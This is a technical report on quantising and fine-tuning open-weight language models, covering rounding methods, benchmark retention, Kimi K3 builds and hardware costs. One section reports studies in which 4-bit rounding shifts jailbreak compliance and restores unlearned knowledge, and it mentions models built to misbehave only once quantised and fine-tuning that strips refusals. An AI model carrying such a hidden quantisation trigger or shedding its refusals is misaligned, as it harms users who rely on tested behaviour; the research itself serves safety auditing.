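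llama.cpp also mixes precisions within one file, because some tensors tolerate rounding better than others. A file labelled Q4_K_M keeps several of the more sensitive tensors at about 6.6 bits, and so averages closer to 5 bits than 4. QuantTrio mixes precisions too, though for its own software. It stores Kimi K3's experts at 3 bits in the first 32 of the layers that have them, at 2 bits in the next 59 and at 4 bits in the last, and it leaves the rest of the model at 16. The experts average 2.5 bits per weight, but the whole file comes to about 965 GB, or nearly 2.8 bits per weight. QuantTrio gives the rounding error at each precision but no benchmark scores, so it is hard to know how well the result works.

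### Training with rounding in the loop

All these methods round a model that has already finished training. A developer can also make the model adapt to rounding during training, which is known as quantisation-aware training. It usually works like this:

1. The training software keeps a high-precision copy of every weight.
2. For each batch of examples, it rounds the weights to the grid and runs the model with the rounded versions.
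3. It compares the output with the desired output and calculates how each rounded weight should change.
4. It makes those changes to the high-precision copy, as if no rounding had taken place.
5. At the end, the developer publishes only the rounded weights.

The fourth step deliberately ignores rounding when calculating the effect of a tiny change in a weight. Such a change nearly always leaves the rounded value the same, so an exact calculation would give an effect of zero and no weight would ever move. Ignoring rounding lets small changes build up in the high-precision copy until a weight rounds to the next value. The model gradually settles on weights that still work after rounding.

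Moonshot AI included rounding in Kimi K3's training from supervised fine-tuning onward, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. It used the 4-bit MXFP4 format for the weights and the 8-bit MXFP8 format for the activations.

MXFP4 uses an uneven grid. Each 4-bit code stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these, and 32 weights share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. That makes 4 + 8 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per weight. OpenAI used this format for the expert layers of gpt-oss-120b. The grid is finest near zero, where most weights lie, but it is not always more accurate than an even one. With a scale of 1/16, the first example group decodes to 0.125, −0.375, 0.25 and 0.0625, and three of the four errors are larger than on the integer grid. The format's main attraction is that the newest AI chips can calculate with it directly.

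Sometimes the choice between 4-bit formats makes little difference. Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2.6, in another 4-bit format, and somebody converted it to MXFP4 by plain rounding. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* reports that the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 89.62% to 89.05% after the conversion.

### How much ability survives

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (August 2026) measured how much ability models lose when quantised in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*. The paper covers ten models from five families, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, in 76 quantised configurations, and reports more than 800 evaluations on 11 benchmarks. They applied GPTQ to all ten models at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, and plain rounding, AWQ and SpQR to six of them at 4 and 3 bits.

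They report retention, the share of a model's ability that remains once lucky guesses are out of the count:

retention = 100 × (quantised score − guessing score) ÷ (original score − guessing score)

On a test with four choices per question, guessing scores 25%. A model that falls from 65% to 45% on such a test goes from 40 points above guessing to 20, so by this measure it has kept half of its ability. Quoting only the raw scores would make the loss look smaller.

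For the Qwen3 family with GPTQ, the average retention in per cent was as follows.

| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

Quantising to 8 bits caused no measurable loss of ability. At 4 bits, the three larger models lost less than 5%, but the smallest lost nearly 30%, so the common advice that 4-bit models are almost as good as the originals is wrong for very small ones. At 3 bits the results ranged from poor to quite good, and at 2 bits every model scored close to chance.

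The loss of accuracy from quantisation probably keeps shrinking as models grow beyond 14 billion weights. Zhou and colleagues cite another team's test of Llama 3.1, quantised to 3 bits with GPTQ. Average accuracy fell from 73.7% to 59.2% for the 8-billion-weight version, but only from 79.0% to 77.0% for the 70-billion-weight version.

The type of task matters most at 3 bits. The smallest Qwen3 model kept 55% of its ability on commonsense tests, which mostly involve giving the most likely continuation or explanation of an everyday situation, but only 16% on tests of knowledge and 21% on tests of reasoning. The 14-billion-weight model kept 94%, 84% and 86% respectively. A heavily compressed model may therefore still write sensibly about ordinary things after losing many of its facts, and someone who tries it for a few minutes could easily miss the damage.

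The methods differ far more at 3 bits than at 4. The figures for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model are typical of the larger pattern.

| Method | Retention at 4 bits, Qwen3 8B (%) | Retention at 3 bits, Qwen3 8B (%) | Median fall from 4 to 3 bits across models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 92.5 | 37.9 | 43.7 |
| AWQ | 95.2 | 82.7 | 10.8 |
| GPTQ | 97.4 | 83.3 | 12.7 |
| SpQR | 97.3 | 91.2 | 5.9 |

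(GPTQ's 83.3% differs from the 81.2% in the table by size because that comparison used nine of the 11 benchmarks.)

The last column makes AWQ look better than it is, because on five of the six models AWQ retained less at 4 bits than plain rounding did and so had less left to lose. With the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, for example, AWQ fell by under 3 points, but it started from 86.7%, compared with 94.2% for plain rounding. SpQR's lead is also a little hard to interpret, because the comparison uses nominal bits. SpQR stores outliers and extra scales on top of those, so some of its advantage may come from a bigger file. Even so, a fraction of a bit is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points over plain rounding.

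Zhou and colleagues tested 2-bit quantisation only with GPTQ, so the collapse in their table may partly reflect the method. Lee and colleagues used a different method and kept 69% of the 16-bit accuracy at 2 bits, averaged over four models. That figure apparently includes correct guesses, so it would be lower with those removed. Two bits normally allow four values per weight. Lee and colleagues' method handles weights in blocks of eight and allows only certain combinations of values within a block, so each weight can take one of eight values in the same space. It also needs a table of values, which adds about 0.2 bits per weight in the one case they work out. Their result shows that 2-bit quantisation need not destroy a model, but losing about a third of the accuracy is a lot to accept when 4-bit quantisation loses so little.

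### Why the same number of bits does unequal damage

Zhou and colleagues explain these differences by treating the original model's internal numbers as a signal and the changes that rounding causes as noise. They express the ratio of signal to noise in decibels, where every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in energy. For the error that a layer adds when it receives undamaged input, the ratio splits into three parts:

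signal-to-noise ratio = M + S − N

M compares the size of the original weights with the size of their rounding errors. S measures how strongly the original weights respond to a task's activations, and N measures how strongly the rounding errors respond to the same activations.

The two groups from earlier show why M is not enough. M is 26 decibels for the first group and 23 for the group with the outlier. The other three weights in the second group are badly wrong, but M stays high because −4.0 is large enough to dominate the total. If a task mostly uses those three small weights, the output will be largely error, and only S and N reflect that.

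Using fewer bits mainly lowers M. The choice of method affects both M and N, with SpQR doing well on both and plain rounding doing badly. Changing the task doesn't change the weights or their rounding errors, so it can affect the ratio only through S and N. Of the three tasks Zhou and colleagues compared, school mathematics problems had the lowest ratio, chiefly because their activations lined up more closely with the rounding errors. This fits the weaker results on reasoning tests.

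Errors also travel. Each layer passes its output, mistakes included, to the next, and Zhou and colleagues approximate the build-up with a simple formula:

R(next) ≈ G × R + Q

R is the error that reaches a layer, relative to the signal. Q is the new error that the layer adds through its own rounding, and G is the factor by which the layer enlarges or shrinks the error it received. Small differences in G compound over many layers. If 30 layers each add an error of 0.001 and pass on what they receive unchanged, the total is 0.03. If each layer also enlarges the incoming error by a tenth, the total is 0.16. Zhou and colleagues found that the middle layers of the smaller Qwen3 models consistently enlarged the error they received. The larger models mostly passed errors on unchanged or reduced them slightly, and also added less error at each layer.

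This is a plausible account, and the ratio tracks the benchmark results well. When two versions of a model differed only in their number of bits, the one with the higher ratio also retained more of its ability in 98% of cases. Between methods, the figure was 87% to 89%. Between model sizes, it was about 88% using the median across the model's internal channels, but 48%, no better than chance, using the total energy in the model. The result for size therefore depends on which summary is used, and the researchers chose theirs after seeing both results. They also haven't shown that repairing the error in a particular layer restores a model's scores, which would be stronger evidence of cause.

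### A model with 70 billion weights

At 16 bits, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB, as calculated earlier, and needs at least two 80 GB data-centre chips. At 4.5 bits it takes:

70 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 = 39.4 billion bytes, or about 39 GB

That fits on a 48 GB workstation card, on two 24 GB gaming cards, or in a well-equipped laptop, with some room left for intermediate results.

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues asked models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 breast cancer patients, using hardware that kept the data under the hospital's control. Quantising the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 to 4 bits lowered its peak memory use from 148.2 to 53.6 GB and its accuracy from 95.3% to 92.1%.

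The peak is well above 39 GB because some of the patient records were long. The intermediate results for the longest took about 15 GB more memory than those for the shortest, and this difference was almost the same at 16 bits. Rounding the weights doesn't reduce this part of the memory, so it saves a smaller share of the total when a model reads long documents or serves many people at once.

Two other models of the same size did much worse. Llama 3.3 fell from 94.9% to 84.6%, and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason fell from 94.8% to 81.3%. All three share an architecture, so neither size nor architecture reliably predicts the loss. Quantising to 8 bits sometimes did more harm than quantising to 4. At 8 bits, Llama 3.1 dropped to 65.1% and DeepSeek's version to 11.2%. Zhou and colleagues found almost no loss at 8 bits, so the most likely cause is the particular 8-bit method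 or its software rather than the precision. Hospitals and others who depend on a quantised model would benefit from testing the exact file they plan to use.

In the same study, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, scored 94.1% at 4 bits with a peak memory use of 20.5 GB. It scored higher than the quantised Llama 3.1 and used well under half the memory, so choosing a newer model can save more memory than quantising an older one.

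### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is harder to shrink further because Moonshot had already quantised most of its weights when it published them in July 2026. The model's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits each, or 1.49 TB at MXFP4's 4.25 bits. The release is about 1.56 TB because only the experts are in MXFP4 and everything else is at 16 bits.

Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and fine-tuning models, has published smaller builds of Kimi K3. Its guide, *Kimi K3*, compares each build with the released model by running both on the same text and counting how often both assign the highest probability to the same next token.

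| Version | Size | Average bits per weight | Same top choice as the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's release | 1.56 TB | 4.5 | |
| Unsloth "2-bit" XL | 861 GB | 2.5 | 90.4% |
| Unsloth "2-bit" XXS | 711 GB | 2.0 | 84.1% |
| Unsloth "1-bit" M | 649 GB | 1.9 | 81.2% |
| Unsloth "1-bit" S | 594 GB | 1.7 | 78.9% |

Unsloth calls the last column accuracy, which is misleading because two models can prefer different words and both be right. Agreement of 78.9% therefore doesn't mean that the smallest build gets a fifth of its answers wrong. But the figure can also understate the damage, because many tokens are so predictable that almost any model would agree on them, and one bad choice can spoil the rest of a long piece of reasoning. If disagreements were independent, the two versions would match on ten tokens in a row only about 9% of the time.

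Perplexity, a second measure, also worsens, rising from 1.46 for the release to 2.58 for the 594 GB build. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Unsloth, which made the build, calls it "surprisingly usable" but publishes no benchmark scores for it, so the drop in ability remains unmeasured.

The quantisation method matters at this size too. According to Unsloth, someone else's 619 GB build has a perplexity of 54.6, which would make it nearly useless even though it is slightly larger than Unsloth's own. Unsloth credits its result to careful calibration and to using more bits for the tensors that need them. Unsloth has an interest in the comparison, but a gap like this is consistent with what Zhou and colleagues found between plain rounding and better methods.

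Readers can easily mistake 594 GB for the size of the original release, because guides list that figure under the same model name. The publisher of one hardware guide also wrongly assumed that the weights of Moonshot's *Kimi K3* came at 16 bits each and could still be compressed to 4 bits. The guide recommended eight H100 chips, which have 640 GB of memory in total, for a model it estimated would need 1,540 GB. Another user pointed out the errors in a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, and the publisher corrected the size to about 1.56 TB. The safest check is the developer's model card, which gives the number of weights and their format, together with the list of files in the official repository.

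The hardware figures for K3 also vary because they are meant for different uses. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a minimum of eight NVIDIA B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips to run the model as released. With the slightly older B200, it takes 16, since eight have only about 1.5 TB of memory in total. Moonshot recommends a tightly linked group of at least 64 AI chips, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. The cloud company Hyperstack attributes this to the model running more efficiently when many chips can exchange data quickly. The recommendation therefore suits a company with many customers, and a small group of users can manage with far fewer chips.

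Compression lowers the minimum hardware further. QuantTrio runs its 965 GB version on a single server with eight H200 chips, where it produces about 57 tokens a second for one user. Unsloth's smallest build needs about 610 GB of memory of any kind, and the company suggests a large Mac Studio connected to a second machine with 128 GB. With less memory, the software has to keep fetching weights from disk and runs much more slowly. This equipment is expensive, but a private person can buy it and keep it at home, which is hardly true of 64 data-centre accelerators.

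### Where the saving stops

None of these methods gives a model an ability that it lacked. A few of the 8-bit scores in Zhou and colleagues' tests are higher than the originals, but by less than one per cent, which chance could explain. Quantisation does give someone with a given machine a wider choice of models. Basta cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which a large model at 3 bits could outperform a smaller model at higher precision in the same amount of memory. A person who could previously run only a small model may therefore get better results from a quantised large one, and can also fine-tune it on the same equipment. The risk of misuse depends on how many people can run a model as well as on how capable it is, so quantisation can increase risk while slightly reducing ability. Rounding may also change how readily a model refuses requests.

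Quantisation can only shrink a model so far. Going from 16 bits to 4 divides a model's size by about four and reduces a large model's ability very little. Halving the size again does much more damage, even with good methods, and a model published at 4 bits has already had the reduction that does little harm. Unsloth's smallest build of K3 is 62% smaller than the release and visibly departs from the release's behaviour. Better methods can lower the number of bits at which a model becomes useless, as Lee and colleagues' results at 2 bits suggest, but storing even one bit for each of K3's weights would take 350 GB, not counting scales. That is several times the memory of an H100 and far more than an ordinary laptop has. Going below that would require removing weights or training a smaller model to do the same work.

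## What quantisation does to refusals and removed knowledge

Developers usually test a model at the precision they trained it in, but many people run a 4-bit copy that somebody else made. The benchmark results in the previous section suggest that a good 4-bit copy of a fairly large model is nearly as capable as the original. They don't show that the copy refuses the same requests, or that knowledge the developer tried to remove is still gone.

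### Steady averages, different answers

Two versions of a model can have the same average score and still answer individual prompts differently. Suppose that, across a hundred prompts, rounding turns ten refusals into compliant answers and ten compliant answers into refusals. The refusal rate is unchanged, but a fifth of the answers are different.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured this in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B). Kaya gave each original model and its compressed copies the same prompts, and another language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. The software always picked the most probable token, so running the same weights twice gave identical text.

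Kaya used 8-bit copies as a baseline because they assign almost the same probabilities to ordinary text as the originals do. But across the three models, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the copies' replies matched the originals' exactly, and the judge's verdict changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. The rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points in any model, which chance could explain.

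Small errors have this effect because, when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the weights can swap them, which changes the rest of the reply. A model that would have narrowly refused may comply instead, and the reverse is about as likely. The verdict changed on roughly twice as many prompts at 4 bits as at 8. Showing that compression has weakened a model's refusals therefore requires a shift in the overall refusal rate, not just a few changed answers.

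### Opposite shifts in two models

Kaya looked for such shifts in two settings. In the forced start, the model was given 562 harmful requests and had to continue from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each. In the free start, it generated the whole reply itself to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals.

With a forced start, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya also labelled 800 replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which version had produced them, and estimated a rise of 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. The two estimates differ mainly because the software cut replies off at 128 tokens, and Kaya counted replies that had clearly begun to comply, while the judge often didn't. The evidence that harmful replies increased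 is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

Llama-3.2-3B did not change with a forced start, but with a free start its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. This does not make the copy safer, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%). Its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed.

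Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting. In a first trial of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit copy had seemed to comply 10 points more often, but on the 400 new prompts the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Errors of the same size

Any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding might have shifted these models in the same way. To test this, Kaya added altered versions of the rounding error to the original weights. Some were half or twice as large as the real error, and one had its sign reversed. Six others were random errors of the same size as the real one, made by shuffling it or by drawing random noise.

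| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Real error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The change in refusals seems to come from the particular pattern of rounding errors in each file, rather than from disturbance in general. Random errors had an average effect close to zero, while the effect of the real errors grew with their size and reversed when their sign was reversed.

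The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B. Its three shuffled errors produced an average shift of about −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, so part of the change may be a general tendency of that model. There were also only six random errors, and neither reversed-sign result is significant by itself.

Other 4-bit formats support the same explanation. AWQ reproduced most of the shift in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not the shift in Llama-3.2-3B. The popular llama.cpp format Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly. Its larger size doesn't explain this, because another format with the same 5 bits per weight did shift Qwen2.5-3B. MXFP4 worsened the models' predictions of ordinary text the most, but it did not change Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour, and it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's free-start compliance by 16 points.

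### Why audits disagree

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger changes. The audit covers six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and format. The figure for each format is the largest change in refusal rate in any of the models, as scored by a judging model.

| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
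|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K (2-bit) | 6 | 16.4 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.8 |

In nine of the combinations, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved, so testing only quality would not have revealed the drop. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ.

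Those falls come from a second measure of refusal, which apparently searches replies for typical refusal phrases. The two measures differ by 65 points for one file, so the exact sizes of the falls are doubtful. The general finding is better supported. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first judge on 90% of them, and the new labels did not change the category of any of the nine combinations.

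Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama-3.2-3B and got conflicting results for AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar's AWQ copy refused 23 points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's complied about as often as the original. With GPTQ, Kadadekar's copy refused 21 points less often, whereas Kaya's complied 5 points *less* often. Their different prompts and measures could explain some of this. They also made their files with different software, and if the exact pattern of errors matters as much as Kaya's experiment suggests, files made from the same model with the same method and number of bits can still behave differently. Q4_K_M barely changed refusals in either study, though Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M files after checking other safety measures.

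Small samples and incoherent replies also make the results harder to interpret. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that the original Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of harmful requests, one 4-bit version with 19.0% and an AWQ version with 11.0%. With 300 prompts, the two versions differ from the original by only 13 and 11 replies, which could be chance. In a smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, compliance seemed to rise from 57% to 78% at 4 bits, but the share of incoherent replies also rose, from 3% to 42%. A judge can easily mistake an incoherent reply for compliance because it doesn't contain a refusal.

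According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), earlier audits of ordinary rounding were also inconclusive. Those audits found harm more consistently with quantisation-aware training, perhaps partly because further training can weaken refusals even without rounding.

### Removed knowledge can return

Quantisation can also undo unlearning, the further training that developers use to remove particular knowledge from a model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied standard unlearning methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before quantisation and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

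In one case, unlearning had cut a model's score for reproducing the novels word for word from 99.8 to 13.0, slightly below the 14.3 of a model that had never trained on them. Rounding the unlearned model to 4 bits raised its score to 75.6, while rounding to 8 bits left it at 12.4. On the news articles, AWQ and GPTQ were no better than plain rounding. Zhang and colleagues describe the 75.6 as 89% retention, apparently because they compare it with the 85.3 that the original model scores at 4 bits. Their 83% average is therefore best read as closeness to a quantised model that never went through unlearning.

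The likely cause is that unlearning changes the weights very little. Developers keep the changes small to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues report that common unlearning tests use a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.

In the previous section's first rounding example, a 4-bit grid with steps of 0.057 stored a weight of 0.12 as the integer 2. If unlearning lowers that weight to 0.118, the software still stores a 2, and the change disappears. At 8 bits the steps would be about 0.003, so the stored integer would go from 38 to 37. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the general rule that a change smaller than half a step is likely to vanish.

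This does not make recovery inevitable. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, a change of 0.002 still moves about 3.5% of them across a rounding boundary, and each of those shifts by a full step. The average change over many weights can therefore survive even though rounding erases most of the individual changes.

### Whether newer unlearning methods survive

One remedy is to make larger changes in fewer places. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and trained only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. For one method, this cut the word-for-word score at 4 bits from 66.0 to zero. With another method, the model's score on a separate test of factual knowledge also fell, from 6.7 to zero, so the remedy can damage other knowledge. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also concentrates its edits in selected layers, and more of them cross a rounding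 boundary.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and merged it into the model before rounding. With one unlearning method, the model could neither reproduce the novels nor answer questions about them, and rounding to 4 bits barely changed this. But when they ran the same method without an adapter, the model's word-for-word score also stayed at zero after rounding. Their results therefore don't show that the adapter made the unlearning survive, and they conflict with the large rebound that Zhang and colleagues found. The training settings probably matter a lot.

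Two other recent methods also resist the effects of quantisation fairly well in their developers' own tests. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of removed knowledge at 8 or 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score on questions about the news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8 at 4 bits, still below the 35.4 of a quantised model never trained on those articles.

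*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a broader comparison of six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. On direct questions, quantisation brought back between zero and 87% of the removed answers. With two older methods, 78% to 87% returned on every model. A newer method lost 79% of its effect on a 14-billion-weight model but none on a 32-billion-weight model from the same family, so a method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

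A low score after rounding can also be misleading. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), who examined 150 unlearned models in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, point out that 4-bit rounding can lower scores by making the model's text worse, whether or not the knowledge remains. This effect may have hidden some recovery in *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark that found no general rebound on a measure of text overlap.

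*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) has the most relevant result for dangerous capabilities. With one unlearning method, quantising the model to 4 bits raised its score on questions about the novels from 2.1 to 30.3. When the same method was used to remove hazardous knowledge, accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed at 28% after quantisation, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This is somewhat reassuring, but the paper made this comparison for only two methods. The unlearned model also produced gibberish in an example answer, so the method may have damaged more than the model's hazardous knowledge.

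### Testing the file people will run

Nobody has found a dependable substitute for testing a compressed file's behaviour directly. Kaya's half-size error made Llama-3.2-3B 5.8 points less compliant but hardly affected its predictions of ordinary text, so a standard quality check would probably have missed the change. Inspecting the model's activations is also unreliable. Refusals in these models depend largely on one direction in the activations, but Kaya found files that shifted the activations along it without changing the model's behaviour. Kadadekar found the direction almost intact in every AWQ and GPTQ file examined, including those whose refusals had collapsed.

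A useful test gives the original and compressed files the same prompts, both harmless and harmful, in the software people will use. It also needs enough prompts. If 18% of verdicts change, as in Kaya's forced-start test of Qwen2.5-3B, 562 prompts give a margin of error of about 3.5 points. With 100 prompts the margin is about 8 points, too wide to detect a 6-point shift. Kaya recommends 8-bit files where memory allows, because none of them shifted significantly after correction. The developer of a model that has been through unlearning can round it to 4 bits and repeat the knowledge tests before publishing anything.

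Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once quantised. Anyone who relies on a third party's model therefore needs to test the quantised copy itself, even if the full-precision version has passed. Recording that copy's checksum with the results identifies the exact file tested.

Developers can spare users some of this work by publishing and testing a 4-bit version themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Businesses and ordinary users who depend on a model's trained refusals benefit most. Someone who wants harmful answers has little reason to search for a quantised version with weakened refusals, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals directly.

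## How fine-tuning adds abilities to a released model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples or tasks. It can make a released model much better at a particular job, occasionally better than the leading hosted models. Fine-tuning a small model can take less than an hour on one chip. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones easier to use. The answer affects how well a developer can predict, before release, what a model will be able to do after other people fine-tune it.

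### Training on examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects prompts and good answers to them. The software then works through the answers one token at a time:

1. It runs the model on the prompt and the answer so far, and reads off the probability p that the model gives to the next token of the good answer.
2. It calculates the loss, −log p, which is zero if the model was certain of that token and grows as p falls.
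3. It calculates the gradient g for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.
4. It replaces each weight w with w − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.30. A step that raises the probability to 0.12 lowers the loss to 2.12. In practice, the software averages the gradients over a batch of examples before each step.

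Supervised fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, so it can in principle teach anything that text can, including facts, methods and the commands of a particular program. Its main limit is that somebody has to supply the right answers. *String* (2026) describes a typical use, in which the developers of a system for AI agents fine-tuned four open-weight models on records of tasks that agents had already completed in that system. On 20 new tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B went from 12 successes to 14, and its average output fell from 346 tokens to 122. The two extra successes could be luck, but the drop in output is more convincing because all four models cut theirs by at least half. The models no longer had to work out the system's commands by trial and error.

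### Training on attempts

Reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers but no worked solutions. In a widely used version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task and a checker gives each a score, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The software compares each score with the group's:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

It then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in the other attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

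If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. A trainer can sometimes overcome this by adding easier tasks. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model that never solved a hard path-finding puzzle began to solve it after training on a mixture that included simpler versions. The model apparently learned useful steps on the simple puzzles, such as following a branch to its end and going back, then combined them on the hard one.

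### Adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to each of the chosen tables:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is an original table of weights, and W′ is the table the model uses after training. B and A are thin tables whose product has the same dimensions as W. The rank, r, is the shorter dimension of the thin tables, and α is a fixed number that scales the addition. B usually starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

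For a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. However, every column of the change to W must be a mixture of the same 16 patterns. This is usually enough for a narrow task but may be too little for teaching a large body of new knowledge.

Adapters save memory because training requires much more storage per weight than running does. Training typically takes 12 bytes for each weight being trained: the weight and its gradient at 16 bits each, plus two running averages of past gradients at 32 bits each. A frozen weight needs only its own storage. QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, saves more memory by storing the frozen weights at about 4 bits and training a 16-bit adapter on top. Training changes only the adapter, so rounding the frozen weights can't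 erase the small changes it makes, the way rounding can erase those made by unlearning.

The table gives rough requirements for a model with 70 billion weights and rank-16 adapters on all its main weight matrices, which add about 0.2 billion weights.

| Method | Frozen weights (GB) | Weights in training (GB) | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 840 | 840 |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights | 140 | 2.5 | about 143 |
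| QLoRA, at 4.5 bits per weight | 39 | 2.5 | about 42 |

Intermediate results take up additional memory. Full fine-tuning therefore needs at least 11 chips with 80 GB of memory each, while LoRA needs at least two and QLoRA at least one. Dettmers and colleagues reported a similar saving for a 65-billion-weight model, with memory use falling from over 780 GB to under 48 GB.

### What it costs now

Fine-tuning a model on a small dataset can cost very little. Hendriks (2026), in *MetroLLM-Bench*, used QLoRA at rank 16 to fine-tune Qwen models with 2 to 27 billion weights on 600 examples. One run took 27 minutes of chip time for the smallest model and 103 minutes for the largest. All nine runs took 9.4 hours, which would cost about $28 if a chip rents for $3 an hour.

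At the high end, OpenAI assumed a budget of at least a million dollars when it estimated what a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss. Reinforcement learning is generally the more expensive method because the model has to write many long attempts at each task. The trainer also has to find or build tasks with reliable checks, and specialised expertise may cost more than the chips.

Very large models are harder to fine-tune because they need so much memory. Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a minimum of 2 terabytes of chip memory to run it at 16 bits. Full fine-tuning, at 12 bytes per weight, would need nearly 12 terabytes. But customers can rent the equipment through a fine-tuning service. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Thinking Machines Lab's service, Tinker, opened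 to everyone in December 2025 and added Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. A customer writes a simple program as if for one processor, and Tinker spreads the work over many chips.

### Sharing and merging

An adapter for the 70-billion-weight model above takes about 0.4 GB, compared with 140 GB for the model, so people can publish and download it easily. Anyone who already has the original can load the adapter beside it, and a company can keep one copy of the model in memory and switch adapters for different customers. A user can also calculate W′ once and save the result as an ordinary model, which runs at the original speed and doesn't show that its maker used an adapter.

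People also merge whole models. If two people have fine-tuned the same original, W₀, into W₁ and W₂, a common recipe adds both sets of changes to it:

W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

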